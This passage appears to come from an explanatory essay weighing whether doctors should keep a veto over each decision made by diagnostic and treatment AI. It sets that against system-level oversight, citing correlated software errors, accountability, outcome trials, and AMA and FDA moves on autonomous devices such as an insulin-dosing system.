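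In *AI sees data. Clinicians see people*, Ackerson (2026) recalls working as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit. Sometimes the scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but something felt wrong and she acted on it. She writes that the outcome would have been different if she had deferred to the data. This is an anecdote from someone who now works for a consultancy, and it leaves out any occasions when her instinct was mistaken. Still, software can use only the data it receives, and a person in the room may notice a change before anyone records it. This is a reason to give a veto to clinicians who have seen the patient, but a much weaker reason to give one to a doctor who reviews only the record the software has already read.

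#### Patients' values

Gupta points out that a correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted. For example, surgery might add some months to the life of an 85-year-old man with a slow-growing cancer, but he might prefer to spend the summer at home.

The reply is strongest for treatment, which covers two of the JAMA article's five tasks if chronic disease care is included. It is weaker for diagnosis, since a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't. The veto it supports also belongs to the patient. A good doctor can help him use it, but a doctor may also press her own preferences on him, and software might learn to ask about the patient's.

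#### Accountability

A hospital can answer for a machine that no doctor checks case by case, as it already does for its laboratory analysers, so patients can know whom to blame even if no doctor has the final say. The law could require the hospital to pay for errors, explain them and fix the system. Giving a doctor a veto only so that she can take the blame would recreate the "liability sink" without making care safer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them, so the claim that an accountable doctor improves results also lacks evidence.

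Accountability is therefore a reason for a named organisation to oversee the AI. Patients should also have someone who can explain a decision to them, but that person doesn't need to approve every result in advance.

#### The same error everywhere

Copies of the same software make the same mistakes, while doctors at least sometimes make different ones. Suppose that doctors miss a disease in 20% of patients who have it and a system misses it in 10%. The system does better at the first visit. But if the patients it missed go to another hospital that uses the same system with the same information, it will miss all of them again, leaving 10% undiagnosed. If two doctors' errors were unrelated, only 4% of patients would remain undiagnosed after seeing both.

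The contrast is smaller in practice, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and a patient's symptoms change between visits. But a second opinion from the same software adds very little to the first, and a faulty update could affect every hospital using that software on the same day.

A doctor's veto protects against this only if she judges independently of the software, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that she often doesn't once she has seen its output. Hospitals would do better to audit results, test each update and use a different product for second opinions. They also need some clinicians who read cases without the software.

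#### Someone who can take over

Emanuel concedes that when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down, hospitals will need skilled doctors who don't rely solely on AI. This is a strong reason for doctors to maintain their skills, but not for them to approve every decision while the system is running. Approving the software's answers may also be a poor way to practice those skills.

| Reply | Does it support a veto on each case? | Does it support oversight of the system? |
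|---|---|---|
| AI alone hasn't been shown to improve patients' outcomes | Yes, until trials show otherwise | Yes |
| A clinician may know something the software doesn't | Yes, if she has seen the patient | Yes, with a way to raise concerns |
| Treatment depends on what the patient values | Yes, but the patient's own veto | Only in part |
| Someone must answer for harm | No | Yes |
| One system can repeat an error at every site | Only if the doctor judges independently | Yes |
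| Someone must take over when the system fails | No | Yes |

The best reason for doctors to keep a general veto today is the lack of outcome trials, but that reason is temporary. A hospital could reasonably drop the veto for a task once a trial in patients like its own had found that they did at least as well with AI alone as with doctors who use it. Such a trial would have to be large. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions in primary care would take more than 100,000 patients.

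### Where policy is moving

The AMA rejects an autonomous AI doctor. Its August 2026 press release, "AMA: Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor", separates AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The AMA's position may be closer to the JAMA paper's than it looks. Whyte told Axios that he doesn't think performing a diagnostic test is, by itself, the practice of medicine, and the AMA's framework doesn't aim to preserve every task. Both sides could accept software that does most of the diagnosing, but they would still disagree about who has the final say.

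The AMA is also preparing for the possibility that regulators will license such systems. In June its delegates ordered a study of the regulation and licensing of autonomous and semiautonomous AI, and how these might affect the profession and the doctor-patient relationship, according to the resolution's text in Awesome Capital.

According to Axios, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a discussion paper in August on another possibility, assessing devices that use generative AI much as physicians are assessed. Doctors pass examinations, then work under supervision, and only later work alone. By that standard, MIRA has done well in an examination but has yet to start supervised work. Payment would also have to change because, according to epocrates, no reimbursement category covers care delivered without a clinician.

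Some devices already act within limits that clinicians set, as autonomous retinopathy screening does for one disease. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Gupta explains that clinicians choose the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or direct a patient to seek help. The doctor controls the range of doses but doesn't approve each one, which the WMA's physician-in-the-loop rule would forbid if read strictly.

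This arrangement suits insulin because patients measure their blood sugar regularly, so errors soon show up and the next dose can correct many of them. It would work poorly for diagnosing cancer. Even with insulin, a dose can be within the permitted range and still be wrong for that day. If a patient has a stomach infection and has stopped eating, her usual dose could lower her blood sugar dangerously. She has to know when to ignore the instruction, and the system has to include the right questions.

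Somebody also has to check whether the limits are working. A resolution submitted to the AMA in April 2026 proposed regular meetings, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations, including delayed consequences. A clinic using a device such as UpDoc could look for episodes of low blood sugar at these meetings and tighten the limits where the episodes cluster.
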